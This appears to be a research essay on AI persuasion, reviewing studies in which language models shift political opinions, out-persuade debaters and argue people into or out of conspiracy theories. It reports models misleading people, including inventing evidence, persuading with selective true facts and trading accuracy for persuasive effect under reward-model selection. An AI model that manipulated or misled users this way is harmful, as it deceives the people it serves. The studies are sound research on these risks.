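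The largest persuasion study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100, chatted for nine minutes on average with a model set up to persuade them of a particular position, and then rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference in agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

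This rating arrives within minutes and costs little, so it is convenient for training. The team used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a person's opinion will shift. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

Using a reward model to choose among replies added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 points on two open models. The smaller one, with eight billion parameters, became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained heavily gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose from.

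The team also used a language model to fact-check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The table shows how four changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
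| Model imitates about 9,000 persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 replaces the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Prompt tells the model to make up information (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

Optimizing the quick measure reduced accuracy somewhat, but the last row suggests that false claims weren't what persuaded people. The number of claims was a much better predictor of persuasion. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong.

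In the 500 conversations the team identified as likely to be the most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, they made an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. A person in one of those 500 conversations therefore received roughly 6.6 false claims and 15.5 true ones, compared with 0.9 and 4.7 in the average conversation.

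A loss of 2.2 points is small, but choosing among 12 replies is mild optimization compared with R1-Zero's 10,400 updates. The much larger loss between the two versions of GPT-4o is harder to interpret, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained them. The company may have been optimizing for something quite different from persuasion.

### Debaters, canvassers and the months afterwards

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

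| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more text faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

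Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. A developer who rewarded a model for how well-informed Bob feels would therefore reward false claims about as much as true ones.

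The AI also persuaded people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over a control group. Professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

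An opinion measured minutes after a conversation is a proxy for what a campaign wants on election day. Persuasion is easy to measure only if the developer accepts this early measurement, because the effect measured later is about a seventh as large. A developer who trained on the later effect would need roughly 50 times as many conversations to overcome the same noise, or about 2.8 million instead of 56,283.

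In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai raised a worry about AI-powered propaganda that makes all humans "effectively insane", which he described as an extreme case of machine learning getting what we can measure. It is somewhat reassuring that 85% of the effect faded within months, but participants had only a few short conversations, and the effects of daily ones could add up.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

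The best-known experiments on moving people towards the truth concern conspiracy theories. A participant describes a theory they believe, and a model summarizes it in one statement. The participant rates their confidence in the statement from 0 to 100, discusses it with a model that argues against it, and rates it again. The researchers who first ran this experiment, in 2024, found that confidence fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. They followed participants for two months and described the reductions as durable.

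In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment and varied its parts. In their second study, average confidence in the theory fell 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Of those who had leaned towards believing the theory, 23% ended up leaning against it.

Their other study tested which parts of the conversation mattered. The standard version lowered confidence by 10.9 points. A model instructed to inform people rather than persuade them did about as well, at 11.6 points, although the study could have missed a difference of up to about 6 points. Without facts or reasoned arguments, the reduction was only 3.8 points.

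Informing people and persuading them were therefore nearly the same here. But the experimenters knew which way an accurate conversation should move people, and had the model argue in that direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had the model argue either for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. The figures are average changes in belief.

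| Model | Argues for the theory | Argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the accuracy instruction, the model misled people about as effectively as it corrected them. In the first experiment, people rated the misleading model's arguments as slightly stronger. A model that can change people's minds therefore doesn't necessarily make their beliefs more accurate.

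Instructing the model to be accurate removed about two-thirds of the misleading effect and left the beneficial one almost intact. In 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against it. In the rest, it could still mislead people with true statements by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised people's belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when the prompt asked them to promote it and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory anyway, and belief fell by 14 points. A model can evidently be persuasive without being willing to mislead people.

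Truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a theory was more likely to change a belief by 40 points or more than arguing for one, and when a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Both results suggest that people are better protected when they hear a reply than when they hear only one persuader.

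### Learning facts and forecasting events

In other experiments, participants do the research themselves. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in the UK research political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements before and after the research. In the statistical model, agreement was 0.67 higher for true statements than for false ones overall. Research widened this gap by 0.26, with a difference of only 0.02 between chatbots and search. Chatbot users took 6% to 10% less time.

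The team then told GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen view or to flatter the user's existing views, and people still learned about as much. This is evidence that trying to persuade people doesn't always leave them less well informed, though a prompt is much weaker than training a model on thousands of cases where someone's mind was changed. *AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, also found in two American experiments that ChatGPT users learned more than people with no outside help but not substantively more than people using Google.

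Forecasting can test whether language models help people find the truth on questions that nobody can answer yet. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people made six forecasts with the help of a language model. People who used either of two advanced assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, whose weaker model gave no numerical predictions. One of the advanced assistants was deliberately made overconfident, but it still helped. The improvement doesn't show that people reasoned better, though, because they may have just moved their forecasts towards the assistant's.

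The experiment closest to Bob's situation studied California voters deciding on ballot initiatives in November 2024. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some of them a chatbot based on the official voter guide and others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot improved voters' answers to in-depth questions and reduced their overconfidence. Both effects are worth having, but neither shows whether people voted in line with their own values.

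### Is truth harder to train for, or has it had less training?

These results don't show that AI is better at persuading people than at informing them, because the experiments used different scales and involved different amounts of effort. The persuasion team trained a reward model on tens of thousands of measured changes of opinion. The experiments on truth used existing models, sometimes with special instructions, and none trained a model to make people's beliefs more accurate.

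For questions with known answers, a developer could do this with much the same method. Suppose a participant's confidence in a statement is p₀ before the conversation and p₁ afterwards, and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The reward could be the reduction in squared error:

r = (p₀ − y)² − (p₁ − y)²

Bob's confidence that Alice voted to close a library rises from 60% to 80%. A reward equal to the drop in his squared error would be 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12 if she did and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 if she didn't. A reward for persuading him that she did would be the same in both cases.

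This score is about as quick and easy to collect as a rating of agreement. So for settled facts, helping people find the truth is not especially hard to measure, at least right after the conversation. The evidence on settled facts fits a lack of training better than an inherent weakness.

But when Bob asks whether a better hospital is worth higher taxes, there is no right answer to use as y in the formula. A developer could still score his knowledge of hospital waiting times and tax rates, but the model could get full marks by teaching him ten true facts that all favour one side. A persuasion reward needs no right answer, so it works just as well on this question as on the library question. The 2026 persuasion study used policy questions of this kind, and 48% of the people who initially opposed the assigned position supported it after talking to an AI.

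An experiment could test how much of the difference comes from a lack of training. Researchers would have one model generate 12 candidate replies per turn, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. A reward model would pick the reply that should shift opinion the most in one version, and the reply that should make beliefs most accurate in another. A third version would send an unselected reply. Participants would discuss new issues with one of the three versions, and researchers would measure their opinions and the accuracy of their beliefs immediately afterwards and again months later.

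If the accuracy version improved on its measure by about as many standard deviations as the persuasion version did on its own, the present imbalance would be mostly due to unequal effort. Repeating the test with 1,000 candidates would show whether optimizing for persuasion reduces accuracy more as the optimization gets stronger.

The researchers should also ask about events in the following six months. Nobody would know the answers during the conversations, so a model couldn't succeed just by arguing for an answer it already knew. If people who had used the accuracy version made better forecasts, that would suggest its training carries over to questions nobody could score at the time.

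Even this would leave out Bob's choice between the hospital and lower taxes. Researchers could ask whether he still stood by his decision after hearing the best case for the other side, but he might stand by it even if a skilled persuader had led him to it.
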